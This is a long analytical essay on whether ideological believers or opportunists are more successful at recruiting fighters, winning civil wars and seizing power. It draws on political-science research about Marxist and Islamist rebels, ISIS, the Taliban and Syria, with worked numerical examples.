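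Krcmaric also asks whether the argument applies to other ideologies. Walter limits her theory to religious groups in civil wars but suspects that it holds more widely. She lists five radical movements that competed well in their wars: the Shining Path in Peru, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, the FARC in Colombia and the Maoists in China, who were the only ones to take over a state.

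### Screening recruits

The idea that strict demands can strengthen a group comes from the economics of religion, particularly Laurence Iannaccone's work on strict churches. A congregation produces things its members share, such as fellowship, singing and help in hard times. Someone can enjoy these while contributing very little, and a church has no good way to measure effort. But it can require unusual clothes or forbid alcohol. Half-hearted members then leave, because they get too little out of the church to put up with such rules every day. Those who remain contribute more, so each of them also gets more back. In *The Market for Martyrs*, Iannaccone uses this reasoning to explain why sane people accept religious sacrifices that look irrational from outside.

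Disapproval from outsiders is part of how shared conviction strengthens a movement. Carvalho points out in *Religious Clubs* that unconventional dress, speech and diet stigmatise members in the wider society. A man who looks strange to his neighbours will probably spend more of his time with people who dress as he does.

The economist Eli Berman applied the theory to violent religious groups, including Hamas and the Taliban, and Walter builds on his work. Screening matters more to such groups than to a church because a disloyal fighter can do far more harm than a lazy churchgoer, and can even get everyone killed.

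Screening means setting demands that committed people will meet and uncommitted people will not, so leaders don't have to work out who is committed. Suppose a rebel group offers wages, food and protection that recruits value at 10. Believers also value serving the cause at 5, while opportunists give it no value. Hardship and lost friendships take away 12. A believer gains 10 + 5 − 12 = 3, so he joins. An opportunist would lose 2, so he stays at home.

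Now suppose the group captures a diamond mine, and loot raises the pay to 15. An opportunist now gains 3 by joining, so the screen fails. The leaders could restore it by making membership harsher:

| | Believer's gain | Opportunist's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 10, cost 12 | 3 | −2 |
| Pay 15, cost 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Pay 15, cost 17 | 3 | −2 |

To attract only believers, a movement generally has to demand more of its members than the pay alone is worth to them, but less than the pay and the cause are worth together. If it demands too little, everyone joins, and if it demands too much, even believers stay away. Leaders have more room for error when the demands are easier on believers than on other people. For example, a devout recruit may hardly mind praying five times a day, while a thief would find it tedious.

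A good test should also burden the recruit more than the group. Walter notes that training camps require money and instructors, that a public pledge exposes a recruit to government reprisals, and that making recruits commit atrocities turns local people against the group. Strict religious rules avoid most of these problems. Salafi jihadists had to renounce friends and family who rejected the creed. Jabhat al-Nusra went further and sent new recruits straight to the front line to test their courage and loyalty.

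*Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (2005), by the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, describes a rebel "resource curse". Groups with plenty of money can offer recruits immediate rewards, so they fill up with opportunists who care little about the group's long-term goals. Poor groups have to rely on social ties and promises about what victory will bring, so opportunists stay away and the remaining recruits are willing to work now for large gains later.

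But people can be willing to wait without believing in a doctrine. Weinstein's poor groups still promise private rewards, such as land or a position in the new government, and a patient, ambitious man who expected the rebels to win would join for these. A group's poverty therefore keeps out looters, but it may not deter careerists, who are the more dangerous opportunists.

Movements also become worse at screening out opportunists as victory approaches, because the rewards of joining become larger and more certain. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, so many people applied to join the Nazi Party that it closed its membership rolls that May. By then it was hard to tell new believers from people who wanted jobs.

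Groups can also screen recruits by knowing them personally. Weinstein's *Inside Rebellion* contrasts groups that recruit through existing social networks with groups that let in anyone who wants to join. Walter cites political scientist Jacob Shapiro's argument that Hamas could identify and monitor its members better than its secular rival Fatah because it ran so many social services. An opportunist with good local connections could use this method as well as an ideologue could.

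### Poor pay and the temptation to desert

Rebel leaders can pay supporters who would rather leave the fighting to others, but then they have less to spend on weapons. A religious leader can instead promise a reward in paradise, which costs him nothing. Walter thinks nationalist groups may do something similar when they promise their fighters statues and lasting fame.

Religion also gives a movement punishments that require few resources. Salafi jihadists have used *takfir*, the practice of declaring another Muslim an unbeliever, to justify killing dissenters and deserters. But fear can also lead people to join an armed group, regardless of doctrine. One member of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said he officially joined when it began killing people indiscriminately, because he needed protection to carry on with his business.

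The Spanish Civil War provides more direct evidence that belief can substitute for pay. *A cause to fight* (2025) tests a model against detailed biographies of British Battalion volunteers, who fought for the Spanish Republic. The biographies support the model's three predictions: more committed people will give up more income to enlist, fight harder and therefore receive more dangerous tasks, and be less easily deterred when enlisting becomes more costly.

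Believers' willingness to risk their lives is useful to a commander, but it also means that they are likely to die first. Suppose a unit has 50 believers and 50 opportunists, and a battle kills 20 of the believers and 5 of the opportunists. The believers' share falls from 50% to 40%. Unless the unit can recruit more believers, it becomes less committed with every such battle. Conviction also doesn't guarantee victory, as the British volunteers who fought for the Republic in the Spanish Civil War were on the losing side.

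Conviction may matter more at some stages of a rebellion than others. Walter thinks ideologues are especially valuable at the start, when few other people would join. Albrecht (2022), who studied Syrian rebel groups, finds almost the opposite. Successful groups benefited first from "warriors", who were ready for combat, and only later from highly committed "saints", who kept the insurgency going. A devout group with no combat experience may not survive long enough to benefit from its devotion.

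Strict demands can also keep people from leaving a group. Someone who has cut off his family and former friends has nowhere to go if he deserts. This works on opportunists too, so a group whose members rarely leave is not necessarily full of believers.

Armies can keep their members without screening them. Gates (2017), in *Membership matters*, reports that rebel groups that force people to join retain them at least as well as those that rely on volunteers. This is surprising, because abducted recruits would seem likely to run away at the first opportunity. Groups must therefore have ways of producing loyalty, or at least obedience, after recruits arrive. Forced recruits may still fight badly, but a leader can evidently build an army without willing believers.

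Belief can even cause people to leave a movement. An ideologue is loyal to the doctrine first and may turn on a leader who compromises it, while a well-paid opportunist won't desert over a theological disagreement. Walter notes that extremist groups are more likely to split and that their leaders risk punishment from true believers if they make concessions. Al-Qaeda's leaders sometimes tried to restrain their more extreme branches and failed.

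### Why moderates might trust extremists

Civilians choosing a side have to guess how each group would govern. Any rebel leader can promise to end corruption, but victory would give him control of the treasury and an incentive to break that promise. Walter argues that moderates may support an extreme group because they think it is more likely to keep at least some of its promises.

Suppose a citizen values the moderates' programme at 10, the extremists' programme at 6 and another corrupt government at 0. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the moderates would keep their promises and a 50% chance that the extremists would. On average, the moderates offer her 2 and the extremists offer her 3, so she backs the extremists even though she much prefers the moderates' programme. She would change sides if she thought the moderates had a better than 30% chance of keeping their promises. If the extremists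 were also more likely to win the war, she would have another reason to support them.

Walter gives several reasons why people might trust extremists more than moderates. Hard-line leaders reject mediocre deals that moderates would accept, so they may get better terms from an enemy. Their doctrine regulates so much of life that people can predict how they will behave. Islamic law, for example, provides detailed rules and has scholars who can judge disputes. A movement's believers might also punish leaders who break their promises.

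These safeguards are weakest when a ruler has absolute power. Walter admits that the religious judges may be the rebel leaders themselves or people close to them. Armed believers can punish a corrupt leader only until he disarms or kills them. They might also tolerate a leader who steals as long as he enforces the doctrine.

UC Santa Barbara's *Why some rebel victories build states and others break them* describes a 2025 book by the political scientist Kai Thaler, which argues that the ideas behind a rebellion continue to shape how its leaders govern after they win. But people who choose sides during a war have to judge a leader's sincerity long before they can see how he governs.

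Walter considers public statements of ideology weak evidence of commitment, since anyone can make them regardless of intent. Ansar al-Islam, a Kurdish-Iraqi group, spent years distinguishing itself from ISIS, then merged with it in 2014. She argues that leaders can show greater commitment by living under strict rules, as Osama bin Laden did when he accepted financial and personal restrictions that set him apart from many of his rivals.

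This is a problem for her theory. If cynical leaders often adopt extreme doctrines, as she says, people should stop treating an extreme doctrine as evidence of sincerity. She answers that such a doctrine is hard to adopt. For example, a leader who wants to run a Salafi jihadist group needs the support of established clerics, and to get it he has to prove that he is devout.

Whether such demands keep out opportunists depends on how likely the movement is to win. Suppose an opportunist values supreme power at 100 and rates the burden of living devoutly at 12. A 10% chance of power is worth 10 to him, so he stays out. A 20% chance is worth 20, so he joins and lives as the rules require. Strict rules are therefore most likely to produce sincere leaders in movements that look hopeless. By the time moderates are deciding which side will win, the same rules may no longer keep opportunists out of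 the leadership.

Even sincere movements may need to relax their rules to attract the public. ISIS enforced its rules inconsistently, and its leaders often became more lenient when local support fell. Walter quotes the scholar William McCants, who observed that strictness impressed puritans but "wasn't terribly crowd pleasing."

### The will to fight

Psychologists and anthropologists have tried to measure how conviction affects fighters. *For Cause and Comrade* (Atran, Sheikh and Gómez, 2014) describes "devoted actors", who are unconditionally committed to a sacred cause and to their comrades. The paper suggests that this commitment may explain how weak groups survive and often defeat stronger ones.

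*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) reports the largest test of the idea, combining interviews in Iraq with surveys in Spain. The researchers looked for people who hold sacred values and also experience identity fusion, a feeling that oneself and one's group are inseparable. To measure fusion, they showed people pictures of a small circle for the self and a large one for the group, overlapping to different degrees. People counted as fused if they chose the picture with the small circle completely inside the large one.

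In February and March 2016 the researchers interviewed 56 men who had fought ISIS at the village of Kudilah, near Mosul. Nineteen were Peshmerga, who serve the Kurdish regional government, 17 were Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 were Sunni Arab militiamen. In that battle, about 90 ISIS fighters faced several hundred opponents, and more than half of the ISIS fighters died, including over a dozen suicide attackers.

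The researchers asked the men whether they would do each of five things for their sacred values: die, let their families suffer, carry out a suicide attack, kill civilians, and torture women and children. The Peshmerga said yes to 2.6 of the five on average, the Kurds in the Iraqi army to 1.8, and the Arab militiamen to 1.7. The scale is odd because it combines self-sacrifice with cruelty to others, so a man willing only to die gets the same score as one willing only to torture women and children.

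The interviewers then made the men choose between their most important values and the groups they were closest to. Most of them (86%) put a value ahead of a group at least once, and 59% put a value ahead of their families. The men who did so were willing to make more of the sacrifices. Men who had been wounded in battle also said they were more willing, which suggests that the answers were more than bravado.

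The men also compared their own side with ISIS by adjusting the size and muscles of two figures on a tablet. They did this first for physical strength and then for what the researchers called spiritual formidability, meaning courage and strength of belief. Fighters who thought their own side had greater spiritual strength were willing to make more sacrifices, while differences in physical strength did not reliably predict willingness. Together, the two comparisons explained about 19% of the variation in the men's answers.

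The researchers also ran 14 online studies in Spain, with 6,649 participants. Unlike the fighters, most Spaniards chose their families over their values. In a study of 545 people, those who chose their values were again more willing to make sacrifices, such as losing a job, going to jail or dying, but the choice explained only about 4% of the variation in willingness. In another study, with 816 participants, people who were fused with Spain and held democracy sacred expressed the greatest willingness to make sacrifices after a reminder of the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

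In these results, people who put a cause first say they would give up more for it. The results don't show how devoted fighters compare with mercenaries or careerists, because all 56 men in Iraq counted as devoted actors. The researchers also interviewed captured ISIS fighters and members of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, but too few for statistical analysis.

A willingness to fight is also a poor predictor of victory. The men in Iraq rated ISIS high in spiritual strength and low in physical strength, and the United States the reverse. In July 2017 Iraqi forces retook Mosul from ISIS with American air support. Conviction may have made the battle longer and bloodier, but ISIS still lost the city. Records of how civil wars end are a more direct test of the link between belief and victory than interviews are.

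Conviction can matter a great deal when the other side has less of it. Gómez and Atran report that the PKK, which is secular, was the only force that held firm against the ISIS advance in the summer of 2014. This is some evidence that such conviction doesn't require religion. A reputation for conviction may also frighten opponents. Spaniards who saw ISIS as spiritually strong were less willing to make sacrifices for democracy or to support military action against ISIS. Such fear may have helped ISIS in June 2014, when Iraqi soldiers abandoned Mosul to a much smaller force, although corruption and poor leadership had already weakened their army.

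### Are fanatics better at seizing power?

Althaus and co-authors argue that fanatics are more willing to try to seize power violently, and better at it, for several reasons. Fanatics want total victory, so a coup or revolution appeals to them. They are sometimes willing to die, and their common purpose helps them cooperate against opponents who are divided and self-interested. They also readily use propaganda and terror, and people take their threats seriously.

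An ideologue who wants absolute power is more likely to face an ambitious general or a party boss than the very kind person without fanatical beliefs whom Althaus and co-authors use as an example. They are surely right that such a kind person would be unlikely to want a coup and bad at organising one, but a general or party boss may be just as willing as the ideologue to lie and kill. Ruthlessness gives the ideologue no advantage over such a rival. His advantages are dedication and loyal followers, and an opportunist who can imitate a believer may get the loyal followers too.

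Althaus and co-authors also accept that personal ambition can motivate coups, and that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt them. In the earlier invented example with 100 ideologues and 900 opportunists, ideologues were four times as likely to make an attempt and produced 40% of the winners. If they were only one and a half times as likely, with everything else the same, the odds that a winner was an ideologue would be 1/9 × 1.5 × 1.5, or one to four, so ideologues would produce only 20% of the winners.

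Conviction can also hurt a movement, because dogmatic people make strategic mistakes, as Althaus and co-authors describe. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor united a previously isolationist America against it, and the Nazis' contempt for "Jewish physics" contributed to the failure of their nuclear programme. But these governments already held power, so their mistakes are better evidence of how fanatics lose power than of whether they can win it.

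Narrow coalitions are a more serious problem for a movement that is still trying to win. Communists, religious fundamentalists and extreme nationalists tend to see one another as mortal enemies and moderates as weak or corrupt. Fanatics can make alliances when they need to, but their intolerance makes this harder. In early 2014 ISIS went to war with Jabhat al-Nusra and many other Syrian rebels, most of whom were also Sunni Islamists fighting Assad. When American air strikes in Syria began that September, ISIS had very few allies left.

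## Do ideological rebels win more often?

Conviction can help a movement find recruits and keep them fighting, but the movement may still lose. In *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, the political scientists Balcells and Kalyvas (2025) compare Marxist rebels with all other rebels since the Second World War. The Marxists fought longer and bloodier wars but did not win more often. Balcells and Kalyvas had expected them to, so they call the result the "Marxist paradox".

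### The Marxist paradox

Their dataset covers 178 civil wars between 1944 and 2016. They counted a war as Marxist if, at the outset, the main rebel group referred to Marxism, Marxism-Leninism or a socialist revolution in a manifesto or public declaration. Forty-one wars met this test. Of the 157 wars whose outcomes they classified, Marxists fought 40:

| Outcome | Marxist rebels | Other rebels |
|---|---|---|
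| Rebel victory | 10 (25%) | 28 (24%) |
| Draw | 10 (25%) | 29 (25%) |
| Government victory | 20 (50%) | 60 (51%) |

The two columns are almost identical, but 40 wars is a small sample. By a standard calculation, the true victory rates could differ by roughly 15 percentage points in either direction, so a huge Marxist advantage is unlikely but a useful one is possible. An earlier version, Kalyvas's *Revolutionary Rebels and the "Marxist Paradox"*, reported that Marxists lost at a higher rate than other rebels, but that difference does not appear in the published article.

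Marxist wars lasted longer. At any given point, a Marxist war was between 33% and 44% less likely to end than another war, depending on which other factors Balcells and Kalyvas controlled for. Marxist wars also typically caused about three times as many battle deaths, partly because longer wars kill more people. The remaining difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for both the length of the war and the characteristics of the country.

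Balcells and Kalyvas treat long, intense wars as a sign that the rebels were good at fighting. This is reasonable for a weak group that has to survive against a state, but a long war also means the rebels failed to win quickly. Castro took power in Cuba about two years after landing there with 82 men, while the FARC fought the Colombian government for half a century and never took power.

The case for Marxist skill rests more on how these groups organised themselves. In his doctrine of revolutionary war, Mao told rebels to build a party first, put it in charge of the army, and then win and govern territory in the countryside. Units often had a political commissar alongside the military commander. The party ran courts, clinics and literacy classes, and redistributed land, which gave civilians reasons to supply food, recruits and information. About 83% of Marxist wars were guerrilla wars, compared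 with 45% of the others. Some non-Marxists, such as the Afghan commander Ahmad Shah Massoud, studied the doctrine closely, but Balcells and Kalyvas think it was very hard to carry out without a revolutionary programme and an international movement that trained activists and passed on what they had learned.

### Better rebels, stronger enemies

Marxists seem to have done better against rival rebels than against governments. Balcells and Kalyvas identify three places where Marxist and non-Marxist groups competed under similar conditions: Yugoslavia and Greece during the Second World War, and Eritrea during its war of independence from Ethiopia. The Marxists came out ahead each time. In the mid-1970s, Eritrea's two main rebel fronts had forces of similar size and no foreign backers. The Marxist one, the EPLF, replaced village administrations with its own committees and began a land reform. When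 the two fronts turned on each other, the EPLF drove its rival out of the country.

The three cases suggest that conviction and organisation can help a group take over a rebellion, though they are too few to establish a rule. Taking over the state is harder. The Greek Communists, for example, dominated the wartime resistance but lost the civil war of 1946–49 to a government with British and American support.

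Balcells and Kalyvas suspect that Marxist rebels often drove their enemies to make a much greater effort, because they threatened to expropriate the rich and destroy the existing order and looked capable of doing it. Wealthy families accepted higher taxes, foreign allies sent help, and governments tried to win back the countryside with reforms. In Malaya, the Communist insurgency of the late 1940s and 1950s led to heavy spending on the police, the army and the tax system. During its war with the Shining Path, Peru provided more public services in districts that the rebels controlled or contested.

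To test this idea, the two authors looked at 52 wars that began before 1991 and that the rebels did not win. They compared the state's capacity the year before each war with its capacity the year after. States that had fought Marxists gained more capacity. This fits the theory, but the test includes only governments that survived, so it can't show that the extra effort is why they survived.

Marxists also tended to fight states that were stronger to begin with, which could hide a real advantage. In an invented example, Marxists win 20% of their wars against strong states and 40% against weak ones, while other rebels win 15% and 35%. The Marxists do better against both kinds of state, but if three-quarters of their wars are against strong states, compared with half of the other rebels' wars, both groups win 25% overall.

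Whether this counts in favour of ideologues depends on why they faced stronger opponents. If the Cold War happened to produce Marxists in well-governed countries, they deserve credit for winning as often as anyone else. If their doctrine led them to attack states that an opportunist would have left alone, or turned weak enemies into strong ones, then the harder fight was a disadvantage of the doctrine itself.

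### Islamist rebels

Since the Cold War, Islamists have largely taken the Marxists' place. In 1975, no armed conflicts within states were fought over explicitly Islamist demands, but in 2015, 28 of the world's 50 were, according to *Mapping armed conflicts over Islamist claims*, by Nilsson and Svensson of Uppsala University in Sweden. The researchers classify conflicts by what the parties say they are fighting for, and warn that the real causes may be different.

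Kalyvas (2018), in *Jihadi Rebels in Civil War*, lists 39 jihadist groups that had fought in at least 18 civil wars, and calls their record "dismal". He sees them as revolutionaries much like the Marxists, with committed activists and an international network, who tend to build governments in the territory they hold. They also share the Marxists' weaknesses. Their rule often offends local people, including religious conservatives. In Iraq, this helped to turn Sunni tribes against al-Qaeda, and the tribal militias then helped to defeat it. Jihadists also have no backer like the Soviet Union to pay for their wars. Kalyvas concludes that defeat is their most likely outcome.

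Since Kalyvas wrote, groups on his list have taken the capital in two of those wars, in Afghanistan and Syria. That is about one war in nine, or fewer if the true number of wars is higher than 18. This rate shouldn't be compared with the 24% victory rate of non-Marxist rebels, because several of the wars on his list are still going on. Definitions of victory also vary widely. *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war* (Young and Florea, 2025) cites estimates that rebels have won from about 10% to a third of civil wars since 1945.

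Other research supports this. Svensson's project *Resolving Jihadists Conflicts*, which began in 2015 and collected data on conflicts from 1975 to 2021, found that Islamist conflicts "very rarely" end in rebel victory, with Afghanistan as the exception. But governments also struggle to end these wars. *The Intractability of Islamist Insurgencies* (Nilsson and Svensson, 2021) found that Islamist civil wars were less likely than others to end and more likely to start again if they did.

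Settlements are difficult but possible. Svensson's project counted 14 armed Islamist groups that set up political parties as they moved to peaceful politics. Fazal (2018), in *Religionist Rebels & the Sovereignty of the Divine*, argues that rebels who rest their cause almost entirely on religion often have unlimited aims and won't negotiate with states. Kalyvas doubted that religion was the reason, because he believed Marxist wars were also unusually hard to settle. His later figures with Balcells weaken this argument, since Marxist and other wars ended in draws equally often. Another explanation, from Svensson's project, is that outside powers treat Islamist rebels as terrorists while the rebels tie themselves to international networks such as al-Qaeda.

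### The Islamic State, the Taliban and Syria

ISIS and the Taliban both wanted to impose strict religious law, and both fought the United States. ISIS lost its territory, while the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. ISIS fighters were hardly less committed than the Taliban's, so conviction is unlikely to explain why one lost and the other won.

A better explanation is that ISIS threatened many more people. It claimed authority over Muslims everywhere, rejected existing borders and sponsored attacks in Western cities. Nilsson and Svensson report that in 2015 ISIS was active in 12 conflicts across four regions. At its height it controlled about half of Syria, but by the end of 2016 it held little more than a few urban strongholds in Syria and Iraq. The United States, Russia, Iran and the Kurds had all fought it, though they agreed on little else.

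The Taliban wanted to rule Afghanistan. Kalyvas describes their version of Islam as ultraconservative and rooted in local custom, without the expansionary language of al-Qaeda and ISIS. They seized Kabul in 1996 with Pakistan's backing. Despite their local aims, they provoked the United States by sheltering al-Qaeda, and an American-led intervention removed them from power after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But they had a refuge in Pakistan and could wait. In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw its troops in return for the Taliban's promise not to let al-Qaeda attack it from Afghan soil. The Afghan army had relied on American air power and contractors, and it collapsed within weeks when the United States withdrew them.

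Conviction probably helped the Taliban keep fighting for almost twenty years, but it would have helped much less without a refuge across the border and an opponent that could withdraw. Their more limited aims also helped, because the United States could tolerate a Taliban government in Kabul but not an ISIS caliphate.

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the successor to Jabhat al-Nusra, had moderated its aims before it won in Syria. It governed much of Idlib province and suppressed both ISIS cells and al-Qaeda loyalists. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, said it had no wish to attack the West. During the final offensive in late 2024, he promised to protect Christians and other minorities. Balcells and Kalyvas mention the group as an example of rebels who may have moderated under the threat of a strong reaction.

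Nilsson and Svensson (2026) argue in *Jihadist Peace* that Islamist wars become easier to resolve when both rebels and governments cut ties with wider international networks. They are writing about making peace, but cutting these ties may also help rebels win, because foreign powers then have less reason to intervene.

Moderation can't have been enough, however. The group had already broken with al-Qaeda when Assad's army, with Russian air support, took a large part of Idlib from it in 2019 and early 2020. By late 2024, Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. In *When Rebels Win*, a podcast episode from the University of California's IGCC, the political scientist Kai Thaler calls Syria a "sudden case of rebel victory" after more than a decade of war. That suddenness suggests that Assad's weakened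 position mattered at least as much as the rebels' programme, which had changed years earlier.

Victories are so few that each one has a large effect on the totals. In *Assessing African Jihadist State Takeovers*, Warner and Charles describe how analysts debated in late 2025 and early 2026 whether Mali's capital might fall to JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate. Such a victory would raise the number won by jihadists since 2018 from two to three.

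### Measuring extremism without counting violence

Syria also shows how much the findings depend on when researchers classify a group. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which won, counts as a radical jihadist group if judged by its predecessor's aims in 2012, but as a much more moderate one if judged by its public aims in November 2024.

Joyce and Fortna (2024), in *Extremism and Terrorism*, classify groups by their stated goals at the start of a conflict, because success or failure on the battlefield may change what rebels demand. They measure extremism as the distance between those goals and the political status quo. A group that wants to turn a capitalist country communist is extreme, as is one that wants the reverse. A group that only wants to replace the president is moderate. The African National Congress counts as extreme because it wanted to end apartheid, even though Joyce and Fortna support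 that aim and most South Africans shared it. It would not be extreme under Walter's definition, which compares a group's position with majority opinion.

They chose this measure to avoid a circular argument. Writers often call a group extremist because it bombs markets, and then observe that extremists bomb markets. The same mistake can distort claims about who wins. Suppose that there are 20 rebel groups, half with radical goals and half with modest ones:

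| | Uses terrorism | Doesn't use terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Radical goals | 5 groups, 1 wins | 5 groups, 3 win |
| Modest goals | 2 groups, none win | 8 groups, 3 win |

Radical groups win 4 times out of 10 and modest groups win 3 times out of 10, so radicals do slightly better. The result reverses if extremists are defined as the groups that use terrorism, since they win only 1 time in 7 while the others win 6 times in 13. But this second comparison is about the effects of terrorism.

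Joyce and Fortna applied their measure to rebel groups active between 1970 and 2013 to see which used terrorism, meaning deliberately killing civilians at random. Among groups fighting for control of the central government, those that wanted to change the state's ideology were nearly 22% more likely to use terrorism. Groups that wanted to overturn the balance of power between ethnic or other identity groups killed more people this way. Among groups fighting over territory, secessionists were no more likely to use terrorism than those who wanted only autonomy, perhaps because a new state needs foreign recognition.

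The study did not examine who won, but Fortna had earlier found that terrorism makes rebels less likely to achieve their political goals while helping their organisations survive longer. If radical goals lead rebels to use terrorism, these effects could partly explain why Marxist rebels fought for so long without winning more often. But nobody has tested this explanation as a whole, and groups may turn to terrorism because they already expect a long war.

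### What the victory rates leave out

Datasets of civil wars include only rebels who managed to start one. Balcells and Kalyvas acknowledge that most Marxist groups that took up arms failed before they could mount a serious insurgency. Other people who hated the government never formed a group at all. Suppose 200 bands of ideologues and 200 bands of opportunists set out to overthrow their governments. Forty of the ideological bands and 20 of the opportunistic ones grow large enough to fight a civil war, and a quarter of each then win. The dataset would show a 25% victory rate for both, even though the ideologues had won ten times and the opportunists five. If ideological bands were instead more likely to collapse early, the dataset would overstate their chances relative to those of the opportunists.

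Foreign aid makes the comparison harder still. During the Cold War, rebels who called themselves Marxists could hope for Soviet, Chinese or Cuban weapons, and self-described anti-communists for American ones. A group might therefore seem to benefit from its doctrine when it actually benefited from its sponsor. Balcells and Kalyvas looked at 12 groups, most of them Marxist, that received no aid from communist states, and found that all but one had the same discipline and emphasis on mobilising civilians. The Eritrean EPLF lost its communist backers when the Soviet Union took Ethiopia's side, but it kept its programme and eventually won.

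Such cases are good evidence that many Marxist movements believed in their doctrine. Roger Fortuna studied the 25 Marxist insurgencies active in 1989. Of those still fighting in 1996, about 55% remained openly Marxist, even though the cause had lost its main sponsor, the Soviet Union, and much of its prestige. The rest may have been less committed, or may have kept their beliefs and dropped an unhelpful label. Jonas Savimbi, who led the Angolan rebel group UNITA, was notoriously flexible about ideology. He began as a left-wing revolutionary with Chinese training and later fought as an anti-communist with American and South African support.

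The comparison group is a more basic problem. The 137 wars that Balcells and Kalyvas classify as non-Marxist include 56 in which the main rebels were secessionists, as well as wars led by Islamists and many others. Many of these rebels were willing to die for a nation or a faith. The equal victory rates therefore show that Marxists did about as well as a mixture of other believers and opportunists, but not whether believers won more often than opportunists.

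We also can't tell from a movement's victory what kind of person ends up in charge of it. Balcells and Kalyvas argue that Marxist leaders were generally sincere, because many were intellectuals who had adopted Marxism long before they took up arms, and most of those who won went on to build socialist regimes. But datasets record whether a group won, and absolute power goes to whoever controls the group afterwards. That person may care much less about the cause than the believers who won the war.

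## Why might opportunists beat believers?

An opportunist can copy almost everything a believer does to win power, and he can also do things a believer would refuse, such as joining the other side. A believer would reject some alliances and compromises because they would defeat his purpose in seeking power.

An opportunist won't knowingly give his life for the cause, since he wants to live to enjoy power. But this seldom holds him back, because a leader mostly needs other people to be willing to die.

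### Freedom to switch sides

Abdul Rashid Dostum, a militia commander from Afghanistan's Uzbek minority, fought for the country's Communist government in the 1980s. In early 1992 he turned against it and helped Islamist rebels take Kabul. Two years later he joined one of those rebels, Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, in attacking the new government. When the Taliban captured Kabul in 1996, he allied with the commanders he had been shelling, and in 2001 he fought alongside American special forces. A sincere Communist or Islamist could hardly have made all these moves. They helped keep Dostum powerful in northern Afghanistan, with interruptions, for about thirty years, though he never ruled the whole country.

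Saparmurat Niyazov and Islam Karimov kept power through a complete change of official doctrine. They ran Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan for the Soviet Communist Party. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, they dropped Marxism, presented themselves as nationalists and ruled until they died, in 2006 and 2016. A convinced Marxist in either office would have had to resign or resist the change.

A tactically flexible ideologue has much of the same freedom and refuses only compromises that would give up his goal. The opportunist's flexibility therefore gives him a large advantage over rigid believers but only a small one over flexible ones. This advantage also shrinks if his followers are sincere, because they may not follow him when he switches sides.

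### Why professions of belief are weak evidence

Rivals can exploit an opportunist's insincerity only if they can show people that he is insincere. The economist Timur Kuran explains why this is difficult in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He calls misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure "preference falsification". In his account, people deciding what to say in public consider how it will affect events and their reputation, and how uncomfortable it is to say something they don't mean. One person's words rarely change what a government does, so people mostly weigh their reputation against their discomfort.

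Kuran borrows Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer in Communist Czechoslovakia who displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer displays it to stay out of trouble, so observers can infer almost nothing from it about what he thinks of the world's workers.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people in a city's political class believe in a doctrine and 800 do not. When professing it brings no reward, all the believers profess it, along with 5% of the others. That makes 240 people, of whom 83% are sincere. Then the movement takes over the city and gives jobs to those who profess the doctrine. Now 90% of the unbelievers profess it too, and only 200 of the 920 people professing it, or 22%, are sincere. Professing the doctrine has therefore become much weaker evidence of believing it.

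The 80 people who still won't profess the doctrine are the unbelievers who most dislike lying. The reward therefore keeps out honest doubters and lets in people who are comfortable lying, a useful trait in an opportunist.

Kuran argues that people can hide their opinions so well that nobody knows how many believers there are. In early 1990, about three-quarters of East Germans told pollsters that the previous autumn's revolution had completely surprised them. Kuran's argument favours opportunists only to the extent that they find lying easier, because a believer in an unpopular doctrine can also pose as a moderate until he is secure.

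### Paying the winning coalition

Followers also care about what they receive. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow assume that leaders want above all to stay in office. To do so, a leader needs the support of a winning coalition, which may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few hundred generals, police chiefs and party bosses in a dictatorship. The coalition's members come from the selectorate, the larger group of everyone with some say in choosing the leader.

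A leader can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards for his coalition. If the coalition is small, each member's share of the private rewards is large, so dictators tend to neglect public goods.

Carrying out a doctrine is like providing a public good, because a supporter who wants it benefits no matter how many other supporters there are. Suppose an opportunist and an ideologue are competing for control of a state with $100 million a year to spend. The opportunist offers all of it to his supporters, while the ideologue sets aside $30 million to carry out his doctrine.

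| | 1,000 supporters | 100 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunist pays each | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Ideologue pays each | $70,000 | $700,000 |
| Each supporter loses by backing the ideologue | $30,000 | $300,000 |

If every supporter would give up $50,000 a year to see the doctrine carried out, the ideologue wins when he needs 1,000 supporters, ties with the opportunist at 600, and loses when he needs 100. The smaller the coalition, the more devoted its members must be to choose the ideologue.

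Believers may lose power if they deny officials the rewards of office, and Thomas Sankara is a possible example. He was a Marxist army captain who took power in Burkina Faso in 1983, cut ministers' salaries and replaced the government's Mercedes cars with small Renaults. In 1987 soldiers killed him in a coup that brought his deputy, Blaise Compaoré, to power. Compaoré reversed many of Sankara's policies and ruled for 27 years. But Sankara had also made enemies of trade unions and traditional chiefs, and personal rivalry may have mattered more than pay.

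A ruler already in office can keep his supporters without giving them all the revenue. Suppose his 100 supporters come from a selectorate of 10,000. A challenger offers each of them the full $1 million for the first year, but he will then choose a permanent coalition from the whole selectorate, so a defector has only a 1% chance of keeping his place. A supporter who looks ten years ahead will stay if the ruler pays him about $101,000 a year. That comes to $1.01 million over the decade, slightly more than the value of $1 million now and a 1% chance of nine more years at $101,000. The ruler then has almost $90 million a year left to spend on palaces or on his doctrine.

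An established ideologue can therefore follow his doctrine with little risk. The doctrine is a disadvantage earlier, when he has to outbid rivals, but a tactically flexible ideologue could avoid this by promising money first and carrying out the doctrine later.

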